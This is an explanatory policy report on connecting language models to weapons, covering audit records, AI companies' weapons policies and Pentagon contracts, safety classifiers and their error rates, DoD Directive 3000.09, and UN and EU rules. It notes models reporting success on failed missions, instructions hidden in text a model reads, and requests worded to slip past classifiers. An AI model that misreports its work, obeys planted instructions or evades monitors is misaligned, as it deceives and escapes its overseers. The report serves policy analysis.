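For a weapon that takes orders through a language model, the record would need to include the commander's own words, the tool calls the model produced from them, the target the software selected and the signal that cleared the release, as well as a picture and the button press. Otherwise an investigator could see that a person had ordered an attack on "the second truck" but not who or what had decided which truck that was. Ordinary software should write the record, because models have reported success on missions that failed. Civilian researchers already keep records of about this detail. Ramos Silva and Burke published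 their prompts, the models' tool calls and a log of when safety checks intervened, although this was much easier for them because they had no enemy and no secrets.

A matching code proves that nobody altered the record after depositing its code, but not that the record was true to begin with. A state could stage a confirmation, or build a second route to the weapon that bypasses the recorder, so inspectors would have to examine the equipment as well. The state could also leave an engagement out of the record, and nobody would notice unless they knew of the attack from another source.

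One-way attack drones destroy any recorder on board. The operator's station can keep its own log of the order and the flight, but if jamming cuts the link before the flight ends, that log will lack the last seconds, when the drone settled on its target.

Even a complete and honest record may not answer the main question. It can show that an officer pressed "confirm" four seconds after the model's recommendation appeared, but not whether the officer looked at the picture. The method also works only after an attack, so it cannot be applied to a country that has connected language models to its weapons but not yet used them in combat.

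## Can AI companies enforce their limits on weapons use?

An AI company can sometimes act sooner than an inspector, because it can stop supplying the model. In January 2025, OpenAI cut off a hobbyist who had linked one of its models to a gun mount and posted videos of it. OpenAI told the website Futurism that it had found the violation itself and had told the hobbyist to stop before Futurism asked. The videos were already spreading by then, and OpenAI didn't explain whether its own monitoring had flagged the account or an employee had seen the videos.

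Monitoring would also catch users who kept quiet, while a popular video exposes only people who want an audience. Either way, OpenAI could act only because the hobbyist's requests passed through an account on its servers. It had no control over the gun mount, which the hobbyist could have connected to another company's model the next day.

An AI company can enforce a limit on weapons use only if it can notice a breach and stop it. Both are harder when the customer is a military, which keeps its operations secret and can punish a supplier that refuses.

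### What the companies' rules allow

Some of the written rules used to be stricter. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned all "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. Even under the old rule, according to TechRadar, the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft, which had a licence to it and did not apply the same policies. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Maven project. It dropped the promise in February 2025 and now refers more broadly to human oversight and international law.

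Most companies still have some rule about weapons for ordinary customers. OpenAI forbids using its services to develop, obtain or use weapons, and Anthropic forbids designing or making them. xAI's acceptable-use policy has no general rule on weapons, but it bars users from critically harming human life and from developing weapons of mass destruction. Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models prohibits military use and weapons development, but in November 2024 Meta exempted American national-security agencies and their contractors, and later extended the exemption to some allies.

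The Pentagon negotiates its own terms with AI companies. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. By May, eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI's parent company SpaceX, had agreed to put AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Meta and Anthropic were not among them. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* only presumes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI. One of the contractors said that its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror (2026).

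Using ChatGPT to aim a gun breaks OpenAI's rules for private customers, but a soldier may be allowed to do it, depending on the military contract.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026 and published parts of it the next day. The Intercept (2026) complained that the company had released only snippets and was asking the public to trust it. But the excerpts are detailed enough to compare with OpenAI's claims about them.

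OpenAI's stated red line is that nobody may use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract, however, lets the department use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with "operational requirements" and established safety protocols, with some exceptions. The relevant exception is that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

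This promise is much narrower than the red line. It doesn't apply where no law or policy requires human control, and the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons outright. The word "independently" narrows the promise further. When a commander speaks an order and a model turns it into tasks for armed drones, the department could reasonably argue that the commander is directing the drones and the model is only helping. OpenAI's wording of the red line would seem to forbid both cases.

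Another sentence in the contract requires rigorous testing before anyone uses AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". This requirement is useful, but the parties would have little reason to include it unless they expected such use. The contract also bars the model from making other high-stakes decisions, but again only those that already require human approval under the same rules.

OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the old standard would continue to apply if the government loosened its rules. The published wording only partly supports this, because the sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control mentions policy without a date. The difference could matter because the department can revise the directive itself. It then has 30 days to tell the defence committees in Congress what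 it changed and why, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Within days of signing, the two sides agreed to new language after what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called widespread backlash. The additions prohibit the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers, and the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a new agreement. Public pressure evidently changed the contract, but that pressure was about surveillance, and the published additions leave the sentence on weapons unchanged.

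### Does an autonomous weapon need a model on board?

OpenAI relies heavily on restricting where its models run. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the agreement allows them only in "cloud networks". OpenAI argues that models deployed this way could not power fully autonomous weapons, which "would require edge deployment".

The argument is sound for a drone that has to recognise its target after jamming has cut its link to the data centre. But other models in the system matter too, not only the one that makes the last decision. American policy defines an autonomous weapon by what the whole system does after a person activates it, and one system can contain several models in different places.

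Suppose an officer tells a cloud model to find and destroy the missile launchers in a valley. At 14:00 the model divides the valley among six drones and sends each one a search area and a description of a launcher. At 14:02 the drones lose their link. At 14:20 the image-recognition program on one drone finds a vehicle that fits the description, and the drone attacks it without asking anyone. The drone selected and engaged a target by itself, so it was an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. If the cloud model were OpenAI's, it would have directed an autonomous weapon while running only in the cloud. In its test, Scout AI similarly divided the work between a large planner and smaller models on the vehicles.

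Some weapons also stay connected. A gun or interceptor launcher that guards a large base could be wired to the network and never lose its link to a data centre. A language model might be too slow or unreliable for the job, but it wouldn't have to run on local hardware.

| Possible use of the model | Does cloud-only deployment stop it? |
|---|---|
| Steering an attack drone from on board | Yes |
| Confirming a drone's target by radio | Only when the link fails |
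| Giving firing orders to a launcher with a wired connection | No |
| Sending search areas and target descriptions to drones that then attack alone | No |
| Proposing targets for an officer to approve | No |

The last use involves no autonomous weapon, so neither OpenAI's red line nor its cloud restriction covers it, but it would still affect whom the military attacks.

If the weights stay in a cloud data centre, the company may be able to monitor the model and switch it off, which is probably a more important advantage than the one OpenAI stresses. But this depends on who controls the data centre. The Pentagon also used Claude through the cloud, and the next dispute showed that Anthropic could neither monitor it nor switch it off.

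### OpenAI's other safeguards

OpenAI replies that the cloud is only one of its safeguards and that it also has "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software that screens what goes into and comes out of the model. Its cleared employees work with the department, and it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. It says it will not supply models with the guardrails off. It argues that these layers together protect its red lines better than a usage policy could.

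The safety stack includes classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor large ones and may block particular actions. A classifier could easily detect a request to choose which people to kill. It would have more trouble with the six drones in the valley, because an order to search an area for a vehicle can be worded much the same whether the drones carry cameras or explosives. The classifier would need information about the equipment that the tool call controls, which only the department or its contractor can provide.

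False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that the military sends a million requests a day and ten of them break the rule. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 flags a day, nine of them real. Blocking every flagged request would stop thousands of legitimate ones. If the classifier only alerted OpenAI's staff, they would have to read about 1,100 flags for each real breach. If it wrongly flagged only one legitimate request in 10,000, the daily total would fall to about 109, which a small team could read. OpenAI has not published its classifier's error rates, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to reality.

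OpenAI describes its cleared staff as "in the loop", but it doesn't say that they approve individual requests. It describes them as engineers who help the government use the models and safety researchers who help improve the models. They may well notice a pattern of misuse that a classifier misses, but they will usually be unable to tell the public about it.

OpenAI can cancel the contract, and running its own safety stack gives it a better chance of learning when it should. But it would have to show that the government had broken the contract, which allows any lawful use apart from the exceptions above. It is also unclear from the published excerpts what happens if OpenAI's classifier blocks something that the department considers lawful and urgent, since OpenAI says it has full discretion but the department's contract covers all lawful purposes.

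OpenAI's safeguards are still stronger than the customer's promise alone. They make it harder to use its models openly for purposes it has ruled out, but they offer much less protection against indirect uses that look like ordinary planning, or uses that the department's lawyers have approved.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic tried to keep its limits by refusing to sign. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. In autumn 2025, the company and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department asked for permission to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, keeping those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

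Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department also had no wish to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The dispute was therefore more about whether a supplier could set the limit than about the weapons.

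Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what the country needs. Labelling the company a danger is hard to reconcile with treating it as indispensable.

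Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI signed its own agreement the same day.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limit it was defending, which the court called "purely contractual". Anthropic supplied the model, but others ran it. The company couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Software in the government version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't block anything. OpenAI complained that rival companies relied mainly on usage policies, and this was fair, at least for Anthropic.

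The closest Anthropic came to checking on a use of its technology was to question Palantir after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Media reports in the court record say that Anthropic raised concerns about the part its technology had played. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, took this as a sign that the company might make its software stop working, and the question became part of the government's case against Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, noted that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Amodei had also told the department that he had no objection to it.

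Michael's argument about delay was better. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. A unit under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues more generally that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses leaves the military uncertain whether an essential tool will work. The same objection seems to apply to OpenAI's classifiers, which can intervene without a phone call.

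The Pentagon had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged its exclusion in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Lin set aside the designation under the older law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to accept the company's limits, because she also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

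On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that motive doesn't matter. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote kill switch. The court answered that the company still shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions for ever.

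That answer identifies the one form of control Anthropic had. A company can decline to supply the next model, or train it to refuse certain tasks. This enforces a rule slowly, and it works poorly if competitors are willing to take over, as they were in this case.

The ruling could also affect companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers at its own discretion. That looks more like an ability to deny a product's function than anything Anthropic could do to a deployed model. The court did not rule on OpenAI, and the department knowingly agreed to OpenAI's arrangement. But the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to meet the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Such a company might hesitate to block a use even if its contract allowed it to.

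Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided on the petition by early December, so the exclusion remains in force.

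### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Besides using classifiers and contracts, a company can train the model to refuse certain requests. This behavior is built into the model's weights, so it works even where the company can't see the prompts. Contract records published in September 2026 suggest that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. They cover the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with later amendments, though the government blacked out much of the text. All four contracts provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. A passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute shows that the companies also had to hold exercises to forecast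 the risks of their own future models. Working this closely could help a company learn how the military uses its models, but it also gives the company more business to lose if it objects to those uses.

An expanded version of OpenAI's contract listed testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among its deliverables. It defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February indicating that OpenAI agreed to the expanded version that day.

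OpenAI denies that it accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft by the department, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the final signed agreement did not contain it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with the company.

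The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. That counts somewhat against OpenAI's explanation, though government offices do sometimes release the wrong file. Neither side produced the correct file. The 27 February agreement has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of the section's text. The records are therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but only weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to.

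What the phrase would have meant in practice is also unclear. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute reads it as a request for little or no protection. It could also be a request for fewer mistaken refusals. In 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, the model refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An intelligence analyst with a legitimate reason to ask about explosives could also be refused. A contract could call for fewer such refusals while listing the requests that a model must still reject. The published passage has no such list and doesn't describe the tasks the models were for.

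Khlaaf also objects to companies having this power at all, and told The Intercept that private firms should not make decisions about warfare that are the duty of states. Hegseth would agree that private firms should not make these decisions, but he concluded that the supplier should accept any use the law permits. Khlaaf's objection covers companies' targeting recommendations as well as their guardrails. If companies stop setting limits and governments don't add any, the military will have fewer limits.

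### Models that run without the company

All these measures require some continuing connection between the company and the user. OpenAI could cut off the hobbyist, and can put classifiers between the Pentagon and its models, because the models run on its servers. Anthropic had already lost most of that control, but it could still refuse to sell the next version of Claude.

Once a user has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot see the prompts sent to that copy or cut off access by closing an account. The developer can stop offering the download, but existing copies will still work. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests before release, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to refuse less. Refusals also do little when the user only asks the model to move a vehicle to a point on a map.

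Only the licence remains, and some licences don't mention weapons. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under terms that allow almost any use, and asked users in a short policy to obey the law. DeepSeek published its R1 model under a similarly permissive licence. OpenAI's usage policies would therefore have done little to restrict a downloaded copy of the kind its partners reportedly planned to use in the drone contest, unless their contracts with OpenAI added further limits.

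Meta's licence excluded military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from a leading PLA research institute, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its policy. It could in theory have sued, but it would have needed a court with power over the Chinese military. As far as is known, Meta learned of the project only because the researchers had published a paper about it.

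A company could more easily sue a hobbyist within reach of an American court, but only if it knew the hobbyist existed. If the January 2025 case had involved a private model, OpenAI's only possible evidence would have been the videos, and it would have had no service to withdraw.

The Pentagon also has open-weight suppliers. Its May agreements included one with Reflection, a start-up that DW describes as a maker of powerful open-source AI. If the Pentagon runs such a model on its own computers, the supplier can observe its use only as far as the Pentagon allows. The Pentagon's own rules and international law then govern any attack.

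## What do weapons rules require when a language model passes on the orders?

When a military runs a model on its own computers, what the model may do depends largely on the military's rules. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which OpenAI's contract cites. The directive took effect eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared and doesn't mention language models. It classifies a weapon by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target, so the classification of a weapon commanded through a language model depends largely on whether interpreting an order counts as selecting the target.

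### Who selects the target?

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that must give the operator a way to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A ship's automatic gun with a sailor watching over it is a typical example.

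A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else by itself, including finding and tracking possible targets, suggesting them to the operator, timing the shot and steering into the target.

The operator may select a single object or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of target. A language model can translate "destroy those four tanks" and "destroy any T-80s you find" equally easily, but an officer who gives the second order leaves the selection to the weapon.

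The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so one that hits the wrong truck because software misinterpreted the order is still semi-autonomous. The directive calls such an attack an "unintended engagement" and lists faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure.

### Human judgment and testing

The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand, by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, and then let an autonomous weapon operate on its own. The requirement therefore gives little guidance on how much human judgment a voice-commanded swarm needs.

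The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must show trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant staff must also be able to audit the technology.

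Some of the language interfaces described earlier would have difficulty meeting these requirements. A model that reports that a mission is finished when the drone is more than a kilometre from home isn't giving accurate status feedback. One that confuses "abort" with "suspend" doesn't offer a clear way to switch a function off.

But the directive sets no numerical threshold. Developers are to reduce the likelihood and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The officials in charge of the programme decide whether one misunderstood order in a hundred is acceptable.

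### Senior review

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research chief joins them for the first review and the acquisition chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

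An experiment such as Swarm Forge, or the live phases of the Orchestrator contest, could take place before any senior official had to approve the weapon for formal development or fielding. Formal development usually starts only after a preliminary design review, and "fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) quoted a finding by congressional researchers that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. A Pentagon official who was asked about this at a briefing in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons.

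### The exceptions for defence

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review, and neither do some autonomous ones. For counter-drone systems, the most important exception is for supervised local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". To qualify, a weapon must select and engage only materiel (equipment, not people), and it must protect either an installation with people in it or a crewed platform such as a ship or vehicle. The exception includes weapons that defend a base over a network, so the launcher doesn't have to be on the base.

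A base facing thirty attack drones at once clearly qualifies, as does an armoured vehicle with its crew inside, but other cases are less clear.

- A platoon on foot is neither an installation nor a platform, although the Army wants counter-drone software for exactly such units.
- A surveillance drone that circles for an hour is a threat, but it is hard to call it a time-critical attack.
- The person who launched the drone isn't materiel, so a weapon that went after that person by itself would need senior review.
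- A crewed helicopter is equipment, and the exception doesn't expressly exclude equipment with people aboard.

A separate exception covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, and it requires neither a supervisor nor an emergency. Many jammers probably qualify. Another exception lets supervised weapons defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels that are already deployed.

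These weapons are exempt from the directive's senior review but not from its other requirements, which include testing, a legal review and appropriate human judgment. Before development and before fielding, the department is supposed to document why an exception applies.

The exception for saturation attacks relies most on the operator's supervision just when that supervision is weakest. If thirty drones arrive together, the operator may be able to stop the whole system but, as the earlier time budget showed, has no time to examine each choice. The directive requires that the operator be able to intervene in time, but sets no minimum time.

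The exception also doesn't depend on whether conventional software or a language model picks the interceptor. A base could in principle let a model assign interceptors to incoming drones, under supervision, without asking the three officials. The directive still requires realistic testing, which is the more likely obstacle because a slow or erratic model would do badly in it.

### Relaying, proposing and dividing

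The definitions give fairly clear answers for three common ways of using a language model, but each leaves some doubt.

| What the model does | What the directive plainly covers | Where its wording leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Relays a human's choice of target | Semi-autonomous, if the human picked out one object or group | Who selects when the order only describes the target |
| Proposes targets for approval | Semi-autonomous, since the operator keeps the decision | How much the operator must look at, and whether a separate planning tool is part of a weapon |
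| Divides a general order among vehicles that pick targets | Autonomous, and usually subject to senior review | Whether the order already named a specific group, and whether the planning model is part of the weapon |

Relaying is simplest when the operator says "engage track 14" or touches the track on a screen. "Hit the second truck from the bridge" is probably still the operator's selection, since the operator can see the truck and the model only has to count. If the operator says "hit whichever truck looks like the command vehicle", the model makes the selection, because it identifies the truck and the directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets". The operator would regain the choice if the system displayed the truck and waited for approval.

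The directive explicitly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to propose targets, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision. It doesn't specify how long the operator must look or what the screen must show beyond readable controls. The weapon would still count as semi-autonomous under the directive if the operator approved every suggestion without reading it, a habit for which there is some experimental evidence.

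A chatbot at headquarters may fall outside the directive, which applies only to weapon systems. If the chatbot gives an officer a list of targets and the officer types orders into another program, the Pentagon could treat the chatbot as office software. Its mistakes could still determine what the military attacks, but the testing requirements for weapons wouldn't clearly apply to it.

When a model divides an order among several drones, whether they count as autonomous weapons can depend on what the officer knew. Suppose again that an officer tells a model to destroy the missile launchers in a valley, and the model sends six drones. If the officer has seen four particular launchers in that morning's pictures, those launchers could count as a specific target group. The drones would then be semi-autonomous weapons homing in on targets the officer had selected. (Under the directive, missiles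 that lock on only after launch can qualify as semi-autonomous if the tactics make it likely that the selected targets are the only ones in view.) If the officer only suspects that there are launchers in the valley, the order names a type of target, and drones that find and attack the launchers on their own are autonomous. The order's wording and the software are the same in both cases, so a reviewer would need to know how the force means to use the system as well as how it is built.

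A confirmation step that users may turn off doesn't by itself exempt a weapon from review. The exception for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no intended autonomous mode. A drone fleet that normally waits for confirmation before attacking but has an approved setting that skips this step counts as autonomous. An administrator who removes the step without permission breaks a different rule, which requires commanders to use weapons only as approved.

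### Does a language interface need a fresh review?

Adding a language interface to a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't trigger senior review as long as an operator still selects the targets. If the interface lets the weapon accept orders such as "attack any tanks you find", the modified weapon is autonomous and needs approval unless it fits an exception.

An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if it changes enough to fall outside what the officials approved. The directive lists five things that could differ substantially: the algorithms, the missions, the operating environments, the targets and the countermeasures an enemy is likely to use. Adding a language model introduces a new algorithm and lets an enemy try new countermeasures, such as hiding a false instruction in text that the model reads. There is a good case for a new review when the model helps to choose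 or describe targets, but a much weaker one when it only converts "launch" into the signal that a button used to send.

The word "substantially" leaves the department room to disagree about whether a weapon needs the review, and the directive doesn't let anyone outside the department decide. An internal working group can advise the armed services on the question.

Testing and legal duties apply to more changes than senior review does. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the Department of Defense requires suitable tests of any further changes, to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features. Replacing a weapon's language model seems to count as such a change, even when the scaffolding and the operator's screen stay the same. But the directive lets officials decide how much testing to do. If a supplier updates its model every few months, the weapon could need frequent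 testing at a range, or the supplier could persuade officials that a short automated test is enough.

### The overdue revision of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, his national security memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised the purpose as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest, and no replacement appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without publishing it, or the update may be late.

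The order didn't settle what should change. Just Security published an argument in July that the definitions need tightening but not an overhaul, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A new version could resolve the doubts above in a sentence or two, for instance by specifying whether a description counts as a selection and whether software that assigns tasks to armed drones is part of the weapon.

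### Legal review of new weapons

Most other countries are bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it does review the legality of its weapons, and the directive requires such reviews when the department buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

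Lawyers reviewing a weapon would check whether it can distinguish fighters from civilians and whether its users can limit its effects. They can examine a missile with a known warhead and guidance system and expect the next one to behave the same way. A language model's response depends on how an order is worded, so they can't infer much about its accuracy with "the truck behind the farm" from its accuracy with "the second truck". Reviewers would need test results for a wide range of orders, including vague ones, and would have to attach conditions to their approval, such as requiring a picture of the target before each attack.

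Whether the model needs its own review is also debatable. A model built into a drone's control system is easy to treat as part of a weapon. A separate planning tool could count as a "means or method of warfare" when it shapes attacks, but a government could equally call it an aid to staff work. Under Article 36, each state judges for itself and doesn't have to publish the result.

### Who answers for a mistranslated order?

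Suppose an officer orders an attack on an enemy truck, the model picks the wrong truck, and civilians die. The state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, and it can't transfer that responsibility to software or a supplier. It may owe compensation if the attack was unlawful. But a reasonable mistake is not always a violation, so whether the attack was unlawful may depend on what precautions the force took.

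Individual guilt is harder to establish because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and this officer meant to hit a military target. Command responsibility doesn't easily apply either, since it concerns commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a program can't commit a crime. A national military could still discipline the officer for carelessness.

An officer who ignored a readback naming the wrong truck is more to blame than one whose screen displayed the right truck while the drone flew to another. Somebody who had switched off the confirmation step, or fielded the system despite bad test results, might be more to blame than either officer. The directive supports looking beyond the person who gave the order, because it requires appropriate care from everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon, and makes personnel responsible for developing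 and deploying AI as well as using it.

The supplier is the least likely to pay damages, at least in the United States. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, people generally can't sue a contractor over the design of military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. A victim could argue that nobody can specify precisely how a model will understand every sentence, but no court appears to have ruled on that argument for a language model in a weapon.

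All of this assumes investigators can find out which component made the mistake, which requires a record like the tamper-resistant one described earlier. Without it, the officer, the integrator and the model's developer can each blame the other two.

### Where the UN talks stand

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the group's report left out some of the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

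The review conference that followed in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, rather than start those negotiations. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to what the conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP. The experts will report back in 2028. The decision doesn't specify that the instrument will be legally binding, so it could end up as optional guidelines.

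The convention works by consensus, so one government can hold up all the others. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on reports by Politico and NPR to describe how Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, so delegates had to talk informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, a month after the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Supporters of firmer rules, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, made concessions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

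The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) could cover some command software. Its 18 December 2025 version describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other components that together find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. The components don't have to be inside the drone. A planning model that sends search areas and target descriptions to attack drones could well be part of such a combination, particularly if the drones couldn't attack without that information.

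The same words would probably exclude a model that only relays a human's choice, because the combination must be able to select the target. They would also exclude a headquarters tool that proposes targets to an officer. A government could also argue that a general command program used for supplies, maps and many kinds of vehicle isn't "functionally integrated" with any one weapon. The wording was provisional. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three later drafts among the experts' documents before the final report.

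Countries also disagree about what human control would require. Delegates were debating the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegation states for the record that the text's references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant human control over a weapon. On that reading, even an agreed text would add little to what the law of war already requires of someone who speaks an order to a swarm.

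### The EU AI Act's exclusion

The European Union's AI Act does not cover AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company is involved. The reasons given in the Act are that national security remains the responsibility of the member states and that international law is better suited to military AI.

The exclusion depends on purpose, so the Act can cover a model in one product but not in another. A program that finds missing boats for a coastguard may be subject to duties under the Act, while a version made only for a navy is not. If the police later use the navy's version, the Act can apply to it. A company that offers a general-purpose model to European customers keeps its ordinary duties even if an army also uses the model, but those duties don't determine whether the army may connect it to a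 drone.

### Who may disable a drone inside the United States?

The directive covers only the Pentagon, so the FBI or a city's police could connect a language model to a counter-drone system without violating it. Whether they may disable a drone at all depends on other laws.

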